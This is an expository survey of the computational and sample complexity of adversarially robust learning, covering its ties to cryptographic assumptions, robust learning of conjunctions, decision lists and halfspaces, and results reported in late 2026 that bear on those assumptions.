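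The theorem also requires a randomly drawn task to be hard for every learner. Ordinary PAC hardness is weaker because it only requires each learner to fail on some target and distribution, which may differ between learners. Gourdeau and colleagues' construction turns any class that is hard to PAC-learn into one that is hard to learn robustly, so it can produce hard robust tasks that the theorem does not cover.

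Hard robust learning implies nothing for cryptography if learning takes a large but still polynomial number of steps, such as n¹⁰, or if every learned classifier has weaknesses that no efficient attacker can find.

### When public-key encryption follows

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. The known constructions need more than a one-way function. A hard robust task provides such a scheme if anyone can also generate fresh examples of both labels and the recipient can create the task together with an efficient robust classifier for it.

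To encrypt a bit, the sender generates an example whose label is that bit and alters it as the attacker would. The recipient decrypts it with the robust classifier. No one else can tell altered examples with one label from those with the other.

The codeword task with hidden checks meets both conditions, and its hardness proof is the same as the security proof of Alekhnovich's encryption scheme. The recipient publishes the matrix H and keeps the short checks E secret. When n is one million, the sender picks a random codeword, flips all its bits to send a 1, and then flips 331 random bits as noise. The noise changes the outcome of at most about 110,000 of the million checks, so fewer than 110,000 fail for a 0 and more than 890,000 fail for a 1. The scheme is far from practical at this size, because the public key takes about two terabytes and each encrypted bit about one megabyte.

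The pseudorandom function task fails the first condition because only people who share the key k can encrypt messages to each other. The one-way permutation task fails the second because no efficient classifier can decrypt the messages. Natural tasks may also fail the second condition, since nobody generated them along with a robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if natural image classification yielded even a one-way function.

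### Ranking the assumptions

The weakest cryptographic assumption behind these tasks is that one-way functions exist. The hardness of learning with errors (LWE), of learning parity with noise (LPN) and of factoring each imply it. No known general reduction derives one of these three from another, so their order below reflects the evidence for each.

| Assumption | Tasks whose hardness depends on it | Standing in December 2026 |
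|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | every task that meets the converse theorem's conditions | many unrelated candidates |
| LWE | codewords modulo q; evenly spaced Gaussian layers | backed by worst-case lattice problems; no efficient attack known, classical or quantum |
| LPN at noise rates of order 1/√n | codewords with hidden checks | no efficient attack known; worst-case support needs a non-standard assumption |
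| LPN with preprocessing at constant noise | codewords of a random code | little-tested conjecture |
| Factoring | trapdoor generator | false for quantum computers |

Factoring comes last because a large quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently using Shor's algorithm. If factoring turned out to be easy for ordinary computers, only the trapdoor generator task would lose its hardness proof.

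An efficient LWE algorithm would remove the evidence that both tasks in the LWE row are hard. It would also undermine many hardness results for ordinary learning. Vardi lists such results, based on strong forms of LWE, for mixtures of Gaussians, intersections of linear classifiers, and linear classifiers with noisy labels.

An efficient algorithm for LPN with constant noise would also work at lower noise, because a solver can add extra noise to its input. It would therefore break both codeword tasks based on LPN. An algorithm that worked only at noise rates of order 1/√n would break the task with hidden checks but not the one with a random code.

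The pseudorandom function task would remain hard despite all these failures as long as some other one-way function existed. If no one-way functions existed, the converse theorem would rule out hardness for every task that meets its conditions, including all those in the table. The task built from g would remain hard, and the lower bound for statistical query algorithms on the hidden-layer task would still hold, because neither needs a cryptographic assumption.

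### The findings of late 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that both had found weaknesses in current internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms. They say that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected because these rely on different mathematical principles, and they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. Those standards are meant to replace systems based on factoring and discrete logarithms, so these systems seem the most likely to be vulnerable. But the companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trapdoor generator is affected. The statement gives no reason to doubt that one-way functions exist, since any secure post-quantum scheme would provide one.

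The companies describe these weaknesses as unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, published on 30 November. The papers concern structured versions of LWE. Plain LWE draws every entry of its matrix independently, whereas a structured version generates large blocks of the matrix from a few numbers, which makes keys smaller and computation faster. For a fixed number of blocks of size n, the new quantum algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than an exponential.

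The improvement appears only for extremely large blocks, while the standards use block sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024 (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of outside cryptographers, estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of two of the standards. The group expects the attack to improve, but considers it an open question whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

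Degwekar and colleagues' codewords modulo q use an unstructured matrix, so the attack does not apply to them. CIRG note that other results in the papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. An attack on plain LWE taking n^O(log n) steps would not make the learning task easy by the usual definition, because no polynomial-time learner could run it. It would, however, refute the stronger assumptions Vardi uses, which rule out much slower algorithms.

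Better attacks can also weaken specific pseudorandom functions. The cipher AES is often used as one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes an attack on a reduced version of AES-128 that improves on earlier ones by a factor of 200 to 800. The improvement is equivalent to shortening a key by about eight to ten bits, and the attack applies only to the reduced version.

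### A trusted assumption that failed

The 3SUM problem asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. A textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. For decades nobody improved the exponent, and many researchers adopted the hypothesis that nobody could. A similar hypothesis was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps.

Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) solves 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and APSP in O(n^2.9995). Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, the two researchers simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

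Reductions and lower bounds for restricted algorithms had supported the hypotheses. The reductions showed that faster algorithms for many other problems would also solve 3SUM or shortest paths faster. Both problems in turn reduce to computing a small selection of the entries in the product of two long, thin matrices, so one fast algorithm for computing those entries refuted both hypotheses and several others. The lower bounds show, for example, that any method that solves 3SUM only by checking the signs of simple sums of up to three inputs needs on the order of n² checks, but the new algorithm isn't restricted in this way.

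The algorithm also uses old techniques, modifying a matrix multiplication method from 1982 to skip operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication identities without success. A long record of failure is therefore weaker evidence of hardness than it seems, even when experts have been working close to the solution.

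None of the robust learning tasks depends on 3SUM, but the evidence that LWE is hard has a similar form to the evidence for 3SUM. Regev's reduction means that an efficient LWE algorithm would solve many lattice problems at once. This makes such an algorithm more consequential, but it isn't independent evidence that none exists. The bounds for statistical query algorithms likewise cover only one kind of method.

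Cryptographic assumptions have a much larger margin for error than the 3SUM hypothesis. That hypothesis specified an exact exponent, so a tiny improvement refuted it. For a billion numbers, ignoring constants, the new algorithm saves less than 2 percent of the steps. A comparable speed-up would not refute the LWE and LPN assumptions, since both problems are assumed to take more than polynomial time.

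### What NP-hardness can support

A hardness result based only on NP-hardness would not depend on cryptography. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* gives such a result for learners with few examples, by hiding the solution of a logical formula in the labels.

For a formula φ with n variables, take its first satisfying assignment and encode it with an error-correcting code. The target function labels the input (φ, i) with the i-th bit of the codeword and labels all other inputs 0. A learner with unlimited time needs only one input that contains φ, because it can then solve the formula and compute every label. An efficient learner can read most of the codeword from the labels of on the order of n examples.

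An efficient learner that needed only about log n examples would let us solve the formula. There are only polynomially many ways to label that few examples, so we could run the learner on every labelling. With the correct labels, it would output an accurate classifier, from which we could decode the satisfying assignment and check it. Such a learner therefore cannot exist if RP ≠ NP, a version of P ≠ NP for randomised algorithms.

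This carries over to robust learning through Gourdeau and colleagues' method of repeating the input bits and adding a label bit, which keeps the number of examples the same. In the resulting task, ordinary learning is trivial and a constant number of examples determines a robust classifier, but efficient learners need more than about log n examples to find one. Robust learning becomes easy with on the order of n examples, so this is not a World 4 task.

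A sharper version of the theorem ruled out efficient learning from δn examples, for some constant δ > 0, but assumed a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that deciding whether such formulas have a solution takes time exponential in n. Algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the algorithms' running time as 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

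The claimed refutation of ETH has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The effect on theory is also small. Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to a hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for some constant ε > 0. Under a randomised form of this hypothesis, the general theorem still rules out efficient learning from about n^(1−ε) examples.

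Removing the limit on examples would be much harder. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that standard reductions cannot prove improper learning hard from RP ≠ NP alone unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The converse theorem adds another obstacle for robust learning. A proof that RP ≠ NP implies that some task meets the theorem's three conditions would also show that RP ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist, which has been an open problem for decades.

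## Robustly learning conjunctions and decision lists

The hard tasks in the previous sections involve a secret hidden from the learner. Simple rules with no secret can also be hard to learn robustly, because random examples may contain too little information about the strings an attacker can reach.

### Simple rules and smooth distributions

A monotone conjunction is a conjunction without negations, such as "x₁ and x₄ and x₇". A decision list is a sequence of tests, each with an answer, and an input gets the answer of the first test it passes. For example, a decision list might be "if x₃ = 1, answer 1; otherwise, if x₁ = 0, answer 0; otherwise, answer 1". In a k-decision list, each test may require up to k such conditions at once. Every conjunction is a 1-decision list that answers 0 as soon as it finds a variable with the wrong value. Rivest showed in 1987 that k-decision lists can be learned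 efficiently in the ordinary (non-robust) setting for any fixed k.

A distribution over bit strings is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit of any string changes the string's probability by a factor of at most α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. Independent bits that each equal 1 with probability between 25 and 75 percent have α = 3. Bits may depend on one another, but only to a limited extent, because each bit takes each of its two values with probability at least η = 1/(1 + α), whatever the other bits are. This rules out data in which one coordinate always copies another.

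### Two definitions of robust error

Most of the results so far compare the classifier's answer on an altered input z with the label of the original input. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls this the constant-in-the-ball definition, because a robust classifier must give the same answer on the whole perturbation set. The exact-in-the-ball definition instead compares the classifier h with the true function c at z:

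R(h) = Pr over x from D [ there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ c(z) ].

The two definitions can give opposite results. In the toy task with inputs 0000000 and 1111111, suppose the true function is the first bit. Under the constant definition, the first-bit rule has robust error one against a single flip, and the majority vote has robust error zero. Under the exact definition these values swap, because flipping the first bit changes the true label and only the first-bit rule predicts the new label.

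The constant definition can even rank a wrong classifier above the true function. Let the inputs be uniformly random, let the target be "x₁ and x₂ and x₃", and let the attacker flip one bit:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error, constant definition | Robust error, exact definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always answer 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Half of all strings have at most one 0 among the first three bits, so flipping one bit can change their true label. Gourdeau proves that "always answer 0" beats the target in this way for every monotone conjunction.

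The constant definition suits classes that are far apart. Gourdeau's example is CIFAR-10, where no small change turns a boat into a dog. With handwritten digits, though, a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that still answers 3 is then wrong. The exact definition handles such cases, but measuring robust error under it requires the true labels of altered inputs, while a labelled sample is enough under the constant definition.

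### No guarantee for every distribution

Under the exact definition, a learner can fail no matter how much data it has. Suppose the true function in the toy task is either the first bit or the second bit. The two functions agree on both possible inputs, so the learner cannot tell from the data which one is true. But they disagree when the attacker flips the first bit, so any classifier is wrong on the flipped input for one of the two functions. Its robust error, averaged over the two functions, is therefore at least 1/2.

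Gourdeau and colleagues extended this argument to almost every class. If an attacker can flip even one bit, only trivial classes can be robustly learned from polynomially many examples under every distribution. A trivial class has at most two functions, and if it has two, they differ on every input. The proof picks a string where two functions agree but where one flip makes them disagree. It then uses a distribution whose examples almost always match that string on the bits that matter, rather than relying on strings that never occur. If 100 bits matter and each deviates with probability 10⁻¹², the probability that a million examples contain a deviation is at most one in 10,000.

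This doesn't contradict the bounds that are linear in the VC dimension, because those bounds use the constant definition. Under the constant definition, a training example's label is also the required answer for all its altered versions. Under the exact definition, the learner needs the true labels of strings it may never see.

### Too many flips require too many examples

Even the uniform distribution does not make monotone conjunctions easy to learn. Let the attacker's budget be r = 10 flips, and take two conjunctions of 20 variables each with no variable in common. A random string satisfies a given one of them with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. With 200,000 random examples, the probability that both conjunctions label every example 0 is

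(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^400,000 ≈ 0.68.

Yet by flipping ten bits, an attacker can often reach a string where the two conjunctions differ. A random string has at least ten ones among the 20 variables of the first conjunction with probability 59 percent. The attacker can then set the remaining variables of that conjunction to 1, which satisfies it but almost never satisfies the second. The same attack works with the roles reversed, so at least one of the two attacks is possible on 83 percent of strings.

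Wherever the conjunctions differ, any classifier disagrees with one of them, so its robust errors against the two add up to at least 83 percent. If a coin flip chose the target and every label in the sample is 0, the learner's expected robust error is at least 41 percent. Allowing for samples that contain a positive example, the expected robust error is still at least 28 percent, even though the classifier that always answers 0 has an ordinary error of one in a million.

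*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn conjunctions robustly when an attacker can flip r bits of an input. For any constant κ below 2 and large enough r, the learner needs more than 2^(κr) examples. On 1,000-bit strings, for example, it needs more than 10²⁵ examples if the attacker can flip 50 bits. The proof uses pairs of conjunctions with 2r variables each, and the bound also holds for every class that contains conjunctions, including decision lists and linear classifiers. Earlier bounds by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody covered a wider range of classes, but on n-bit strings they were informative only when the attacker could flip about √n bits or more.

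If r is a constant multiple of log n, then 2^(κr) is a polynomial in n. If r grows faster, no polynomial number of examples is enough. This lower bound holds even for a learner with unlimited computing time, so the barrier is purely one of information. Under the exact definition, monotone conjunctions with larger budgets belong to World 3, because the target is robust and easy to evaluate but a polynomial number of examples is too few to determine it.

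### Why log n flips are manageable

Below this limit, the elimination algorithm from ordinary learning is already robust. The algorithm deletes every variable that equals 0 in some positive example. Gourdeau and colleagues consider short and long targets separately.

If the target has few variables, positive examples are common enough for the algorithm to find the target exactly. Under the uniform distribution, each example is positive and removes a given unnecessary variable with probability 2^(−l−1), where l is the number of variables in the target. About 2^(l+1) · ln(n/δ) examples are therefore enough to remove all unnecessary variables with probability 1 − δ.

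If the target conjunction has many variables, the algorithm may never see a positive example, but the attacker can rarely create one either. A typical string sets about half of the target's l variables to zero, and the attacker must flip all of those zeros to satisfy the target. The learned conjunction always contains every variable in the target, so it can be wrong only on strings that satisfy the target. Its robust error is therefore at most the probability that the attacker can reach such a string with at most r flips.

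If the attacker can flip ten bits of a 1,000-bit string, fewer than 1 percent of random strings can be changed to satisfy a conjunction of 35 or more variables. By the formula above, finding any shorter conjunction exactly, with 99 percent confidence, takes about 400 billion examples. The general proof uses cruder estimates that raise the bound to more than 10⁴⁵ examples, though the bound is still polynomial in n and 1/ε.

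The argument extends to log-Lipschitz distributions because each bit is 0 with probability at least η, whatever the values of the other bits. The number of zeros among the target's l variables is therefore unlikely to fall far below ηl, even if the bits are dependent. Together with the lower bound, this argument shows that the threshold budget for monotone conjunctions is of order log n.

### How ordinary error controls robust error

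For decision lists, Gourdeau and colleagues run an ordinary learner and require its ordinary error to be much smaller than the robust error they want. This works because two lists that disagree in their early tests must disagree often. For example, replacing x₂ with x₃ in the list "if x₁ = 1, answer 1; otherwise, if x₂ = 1, answer 0; otherwise, answer 1" gives a list that disagrees with the original whenever x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≠ x₃, which has probability 1/4 under the uniform distribution.

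More generally, suppose two 1-decision lists disagree on an input that exits both within the first d tests. At most 2d bits determine this disagreement, so it occurs with probability at least η^(2d). If the ordinary error is smaller than that, the lists agree on every input that exits both within the first d tests. To make them disagree, an attacker must then push the input past the first d tests of one of the lists. This requires satisfying a conjunction of d conditions, which log n bit flips can rarely do if d is a large enough multiple of log n.

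If inputs have 1,000 bits, the adversary can flip ten of them, and the target robust error under the uniform distribution is 1 percent, then d = 37 is enough. But the ordinary error must be below 2⁻⁷⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²³.

For arbitrary functions, a small ordinary error does not guarantee a small robust error. A Hamming code of length 127 contains one in every 128 strings of that length, and every such string is within one bit flip of a codeword. Split a 1,270-bit string into ten blocks of 127 bits, and let the target be 1 only if every block is in the code. The rule "always answer 0" has an ordinary error below 10⁻²¹. But at most ten flips, one per block, can turn any string into one that the target labels 1, so the rule's robust error is one.

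The strings on which two k-decision lists disagree cannot be spread out so evenly. They form a union of polynomially many sets, each described by a formula that is an AND of clauses, where a clause is an OR of at most k variables or their negations. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if a random string satisfies such a formula with probability below a certain polynomial in the desired robust error and 1/n, then flipping log n bits of a random string can rarely make it satisfy the formula.

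Their proof picks as many clauses as possible that share no variables. If there are many, a random string usually violates more of them than the attacker can repair, because each bit flip affects at most one. Every other clause shares a variable with the picked clauses, so if there are few, fixing their variables in every possible way leaves a polynomial number of formulas whose clauses are shorter by at least one variable. The proof repeats the argument on these formulas until each clause has one variable, which makes the formula a conjunction.

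Treating each possible test as a new variable turns a k-decision list into a 1-decision list. The reduction works for ordinary learning, but it can't replace this proof because it fails against an attacker. On 1,000-bit strings, flipping one bit typically changes hundreds of the new variables that combine two bits.

The resulting bounds are formally polynomial, but their degree is very large. The number of examples grows like 1/ε to a power of order 8^k (1 + α)^(2k²). For k = 3 and the uniform distribution, that power is about 134 million if the hidden constant is one. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether a learner designed for robustness could do much better. Their lower bound doesn't depend on k, so it doesn't rule out a large improvement.

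Some functions are robustly learnable at every budget because ordinary learning identifies them exactly. Any two different parities disagree with probability at least η under a log-Lipschitz distribution, so a learner that outputs a parity with ordinary error below η has found the right one. For a majority vote over an unknown set of bits, under the uniform distribution, each bit in the set has correlation at least √(2/(πn)) with the label and every other bit has none, so on the order of n log n random examples are enough to identify the set.

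| Class | Distribution | Largest budget learnable from polynomially many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | arbitrary | 0 |
| Monotone conjunctions | log-Lipschitz | order log n |
| k-decision lists, for fixed k | log-Lipschitz | order log n |
| Parities | log-Lipschitz | n |
| Majority votes | uniform | n |

All the learners in the table also run in polynomial time, so computation adds no further barrier for these classes. For decision trees, Gourdeau and colleagues showed that a small enough ordinary error also keeps the robust error small against log n flips, but Vardi's result suggests that decision trees are computationally hard to learn even without an attacker.

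Gourdeau and colleagues also asked whether every ordinary learner that needs only polynomially many examples is automatically robust to log n flips under the uniform distribution. The Hamming example with about log n blocks shows that this is false for arbitrary classes. A class containing only the example's target function and the constant function 0 is trivial to learn in the ordinary sense, but polynomially many random examples almost never distinguish the two functions. The question is more interesting for natural classes such as linear classifiers, for which Gourdeau's thesis leaves it open.

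### Letting the learner ask questions

Random examples contain little information about long conjunctions, but a learner that can choose its own strings can do much better. To identify a monotone conjunction over n bits, it asks for the label of each string with exactly one 0. The label is 0 exactly when the conjunction includes that bit, so n questions are enough. In practice, such questions may have no sensible answer. Baum and Lang found in 1992 that the handwritten characters their algorithm generated often looked meaningless to the people asked to label them.

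*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies local membership queries, in which the learner asks for the label of a string near a training example. These queries don't raise the log n threshold for conjunctions that may contain negations. Under the uniform distribution, 2^r examples and 2^(r−1) queries together are still too few, even if the learner can query any string.

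The proof again uses two separate sets of 2r variables. With negations allowed, each set has 2^(2r) conjunctions that use all its variables, and every string satisfies exactly one of them. Each answer of 0 therefore rules out only one candidate per set. For r = 10 there are about a million candidates per set, so 100,000 answers of 0 would still leave more than 80 percent of the possible pairs. The argument fails for monotone conjunctions because each set then gives only one candidate. Gourdeau and colleagues left open whether local membership queries help in that case.

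A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a classifier and a training example. An oracle either confirms that the classifier matches the target on every string within λ flips of the example or returns one where they differ.

The radius λ must be at least the attacker's budget. Suppose the budget is ten flips, the only input is the all-zeros string, and the target is the AND of either the first ten or the first eleven variables. Every string within nine flips has label 0 under both targets, so a learner with λ = 9 cannot tell them apart. But the attacker can reach the string in which only the first ten bits are 1. The two targets label that string differently, so any classifier gets it wrong for one of them.

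When λ equals the budget, the learner can succeed under every distribution. For conjunctions, it first runs the elimination algorithm and then submits its current conjunction with each training example. The conjunction still contains every term of the target, so a counterexample must be a string that satisfies the target but not the conjunction. Each counterexample therefore removes at least one term. Later deletions never undo an earlier confirmation because they only bring the conjunction closer to the target.

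For n = 1,000, about 110,000 examples and at most about 112,000 queries give a robust error of 1 percent with 99 percent confidence. These numbers do not depend on the budget, whereas learning from random examples alone would require more than 10²⁵ of them at a budget of 50.

Learning from real-valued inputs requires another restriction. If the target is a threshold on the real line, the oracle can keep returning counterexamples ever closer to the boundary, so the number of queries has no limit. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore require the classifier and the target to disagree throughout a small interval around each counterexample. If that interval extends one millionth in each direction, the best learner for thresholds between 0 and 1 makes at most 18 mistakes.

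Gourdeau and colleagues compare local equivalence queries to adversarial training, which also searches for errors near the training data and corrects them. But an oracle that answers local equivalence queries needs the true labels of altered inputs and must find an error whenever one exists. Even with ten flips on 1,000-bit strings, there are far too many altered versions to check them all. The oracle gives the learner information it would otherwise lack, but simulating the oracle may be computationally intractable.

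### Whether the exact definition asks too much

Gourdeau and colleagues themselves suggested in 2019 that requiring correctness on the whole perturbation set may be too strict. This objection is strongest against the result for arbitrary distributions. If two coordinates always agree in real data, a string in which they differ may not describe anything, and misclassifying it should hardly count as an error. Log-Lipschitz distributions avoid this problem because they give every string a reasonable probability compared with its neighbours, so the log n threshold doesn't depend on meaningless inputs.

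It does depend on how the definition treats changes in the true label. In the example with two conjunctions of 20 variables, the attacker turns a string whose true label is 0 into one whose true label is 1. A learner that always answers 0 fails because it misses this change. Under the constant definition, always answering 0 has a robust error of only one in a million. Gourdeau also describes a definition by Suggala and colleagues, under which an alteration is adversarial only if it changes the classifier's answer but not the true label. Always answering 0 satisfies that definition perfectly, because the answer never changes.

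Whether the lower bound matters in practice therefore depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer who rewrites a message until it is no longer spam has not defeated the filter, and still labelling the new message as spam may do little harm. But a classifier that detects a rare combination of 20 warning signs should flag an input once someone has added the missing signs. The exact definition is right for that case, and random examples alone may then be far from enough.

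## Robustly learning linear and quadratic classifiers

For conjunctions and decision lists, lack of information limits robust learning before computation does. For linear and quadratic classifiers, a modest number of examples is enough if robust error compares the prediction on each altered input with the original input's label. Whether learning is easy then depends on computation.

### Robustness as a margin

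A linear classifier, often called a halfspace, has a weight vector w and gives an input x the label +1 if w·x is positive and −1 otherwise. Suppose the attacker may add to x any vector v whose p-norm is at most γ. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, the 2-norm is the Euclidean length of v, and the maximum norm (p = ∞) is the largest absolute change to any coordinate.

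If the correct label is y, the attacker wants to make y w·(x + v) negative. The best choice of v lowers y w·x by γ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm and equals the largest value of w·v over all v with p-norm 1. The classifier is therefore right on the whole perturbation set exactly when

y (w·x) / ‖w‖_q > γ.

The left side is the margin, the distance from x to the decision boundary in the attacker's norm. Under the maximum norm, the attacker moves every coordinate by γ against the sign of its weight, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

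For example, let w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 1) with label +1, so that w·x = 7.

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of w | Margin | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 4 | 1.75 | (1, −0.75) |
| Euclidean | 5 | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Maximum | 7 | 1 | (0, 0) |

An attacker with a budget of 1.2 can fool this classifier under the maximum norm but not under the other two.

### Learning without noise

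Suppose some linear classifier is perfectly robust. Its weight vector w must then satisfy y w·z > 0 for every altered version z of a training input with label y. This condition is linear in w, so the average of two robust weight vectors is also robust, and the set of solutions is convex.

For the maximum norm, the margin formula replaces the infinitely many conditions for each example with one. We can add a variable u_j ≥ |w_j| for each coordinate and require y w·x − γ(u₁ + … + u_d) ≥ 1 for each example. With 1,000 coordinates and 10,000 examples, this gives a linear program with 2,000 variables and 12,000 constraints, which standard software can solve.

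*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extends this to general perturbation sets with the ellipsoid method. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains robust weight vectors and tests its centre w. For each training example, an attack oracle either certifies that w is right on the whole perturbation set or returns an altered input z that w gets wrong. Every robust weight vector w′ satisfies y w′·z > 0 but w does not, so the algorithm can discard half the ellipsoid and enclose the rest in a smaller one. It needs on the order of d²b rounds, where b is the number of bits needed to write down a solution.

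The oracle must find a mistake whenever one exists. A heuristic attack that sometimes misses one could make the algorithm stop at a classifier that isn't robust. Montasser and colleagues build an exact oracle from a separation oracle for the perturbation set, which checks whether a point belongs to U(x) and, if not, returns a hyperplane separating the point from U(x). The points that w gets wrong form a convex set, so if U(x) is convex, a second run of the ellipsoid method either finds a wrong point in U(x) or shows that none exists. If U(x) isn't convex, we can use its convex hull, because a linear classifier that is right on two altered inputs is also right on every point between them.

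Conversely, anyone who can efficiently check whether any given linear classifier is correct on all of U(x) can build an approximate separation oracle for U(x). So requiring such an oracle is close to the minimum needed to measure robust error, though a learner might conceivably succeed without measuring it.

When every perturbation set is a shifted copy of the same symmetric convex set, a single run of RERM can robustly learn linear classifiers from about as many examples as ordinary learning needs. Proper learning therefore works for them, though it fails for some other classes, which require a vote.

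### Random label noise

Now suppose each training label is flipped independently with probability η < 1/2. Even the true classifier then makes mistakes on the sample, so the convex problem above may have no solution. Montasser and colleagues instead minimise a convex loss. For weights with dual norm at most 1 and s = y w·x, the loss is

(1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) if s ≤ γ, and λ(1 − s/γ) if s > γ,

where λ is slightly larger than η.

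For example, when η and λ are both 0.1, moving an input that is already more than γ from the boundary on the correct side a further γ away lowers the loss by 0.1 if its label is correct and raises it by 0.9 if the label was flipped. These effects cancel on average because nine labels in ten are correct. For an input within γ of the boundary, the expected loss falls at a rate of 0.72 per γ moved in the correct direction. Minimising the loss therefore favours classifiers that give inputs a margin of γ, and flipped labels don't distort the result.

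The method works for every p-norm. If some linear classifier is perfectly robust to a budget of γ before the labels are flipped, the learner finds a linear classifier with robust error at most η + ε at a budget of 0.99γ, or any other fixed fraction of γ less than one. No classifier can have error below η, because the noisy labels are wrong that often.

### Arbitrary label noise

If the wrong labels can follow any pattern, a learner can only try to match the best linear classifier, which is hard even without an attacker. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) cites four results showing that, for arbitrary input distributions, it is hard to do even slightly better than guessing. Two of them, by Daniely and by Tiegel, also cover improper learners, assuming that certain average-case or lattice problems are hard.

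When an attacker can perturb the inputs, the learner only has to compete with robust classifiers, which are easier to find if the learner is tested against a slightly smaller perturbation budget than they are. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) shows that proper learners need this concession. Without it, under the maximum norm with inputs of norm at most 1 and a budget of 0.5, no efficient proper learner can keep its robust error within a constant factor of the best halfspace's, unless NP-complete problems have efficient randomised algorithms.

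Their proof takes noisy data for which finding a good linear classifier is NP-hard and adds a coordinate that contains the label. Many copies of one extra example force the classifier to keep half its weight on the original coordinates. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can then cancel the label coordinate's contribution, so finding a robust classifier requires solving the original problem. A slightly smaller budget would leave room for small errors on the original coordinates.

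Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore ask for a classifier that withstands perturbations of up to, say, 90 percent of the budget, and whose robust error is at most ε above 1.1 times the best possible. Their algorithm uses an online learner, which sees examples one at a time and updates its classifier when it makes a mistake. If a robust linear classifier fits all the examples, the learner makes at most M mistakes.

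The algorithm starts with an empty list, then repeatedly trains the online learner on the list and adds a random example that the resulting classifier gets wrong. As long as the classifier makes more than 1.1 times as many robust errors as the best one, the best classifier gets at least one in eleven of these examples right. If the algorithm happens to pick only such examples, it reaches a good classifier after at most M of them. It therefore runs this whole process 2^O(M) times and keeps the best classifier it finds.

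M depends on the norm. It is of order 1/γ² for the Euclidean norm and (log d)/γ² for the maximum norm, so the running times are

- 2^O(1/γ²) · poly(d/ε) for the Euclidean norm;
- d^O(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε) for the maximum norm.

With 1,000 coordinates, γ = 1/3 and constants set to one, the first factor is 512 under the Euclidean norm and 10²⁷ under the maximum norm.

### A lower bound that has lost its assumption

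Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that proper learners could not do much better under the maximum norm, but their proof assumed the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since turned out to be false. Under this hypothesis, even approximately solving the logical formulas in the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis takes exponential time. An exact algorithm also solves the approximate problem, so the algorithms that refuted the ordinary hypothesis in October 2026 refuted this one too. The nearly matching Euclidean bound from *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) relied on the same two hypotheses.

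The refutation removes the proof that learning is harder under the maximum norm than under the Euclidean norm, but it doesn't provide a faster learning algorithm. The reduction behind that proof remains valid. It starts from a puzzle in which each of k items needs one of many labels, and the labels within certain groups of items must match. Trying every labelling takes about n^k steps, where n is the size of the puzzle.

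The reduction encodes a labelling as weights and tests it with sums of those weights, in which matching labels share a random sign. With 100 items of weight 0.01 in groups of four, a perfect labelling gives 25 independent terms of size 0.04, whose sum is typically about 0.2. If no labels match, the sum has 100 independent terms of size 0.01 and is typically about 0.1. A good labelling therefore gives a larger margin. This margin is of order 1/√k, so a learner much faster than d^(1/γ²) would solve the labelling puzzle much faster than n^k.

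### When the input distribution is known

Arbitrary label noise is less of an obstacle when the inputs are Gaussian. If the inputs have variance one in every direction, at most a fraction of about 0.8r of them lie within Euclidean distance r of any linear boundary. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, a linear classifier's robust error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points higher than its ordinary error, so an ordinary proper learner that achieves nearly optimal ordinary error is enough.

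The fastest proper learner of this kind used to take d^O(1/ε⁴) steps to get within ε of the lowest possible error. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives one that nearly matches the best improper running time of about d^(1/ε²), which lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest is necessary.

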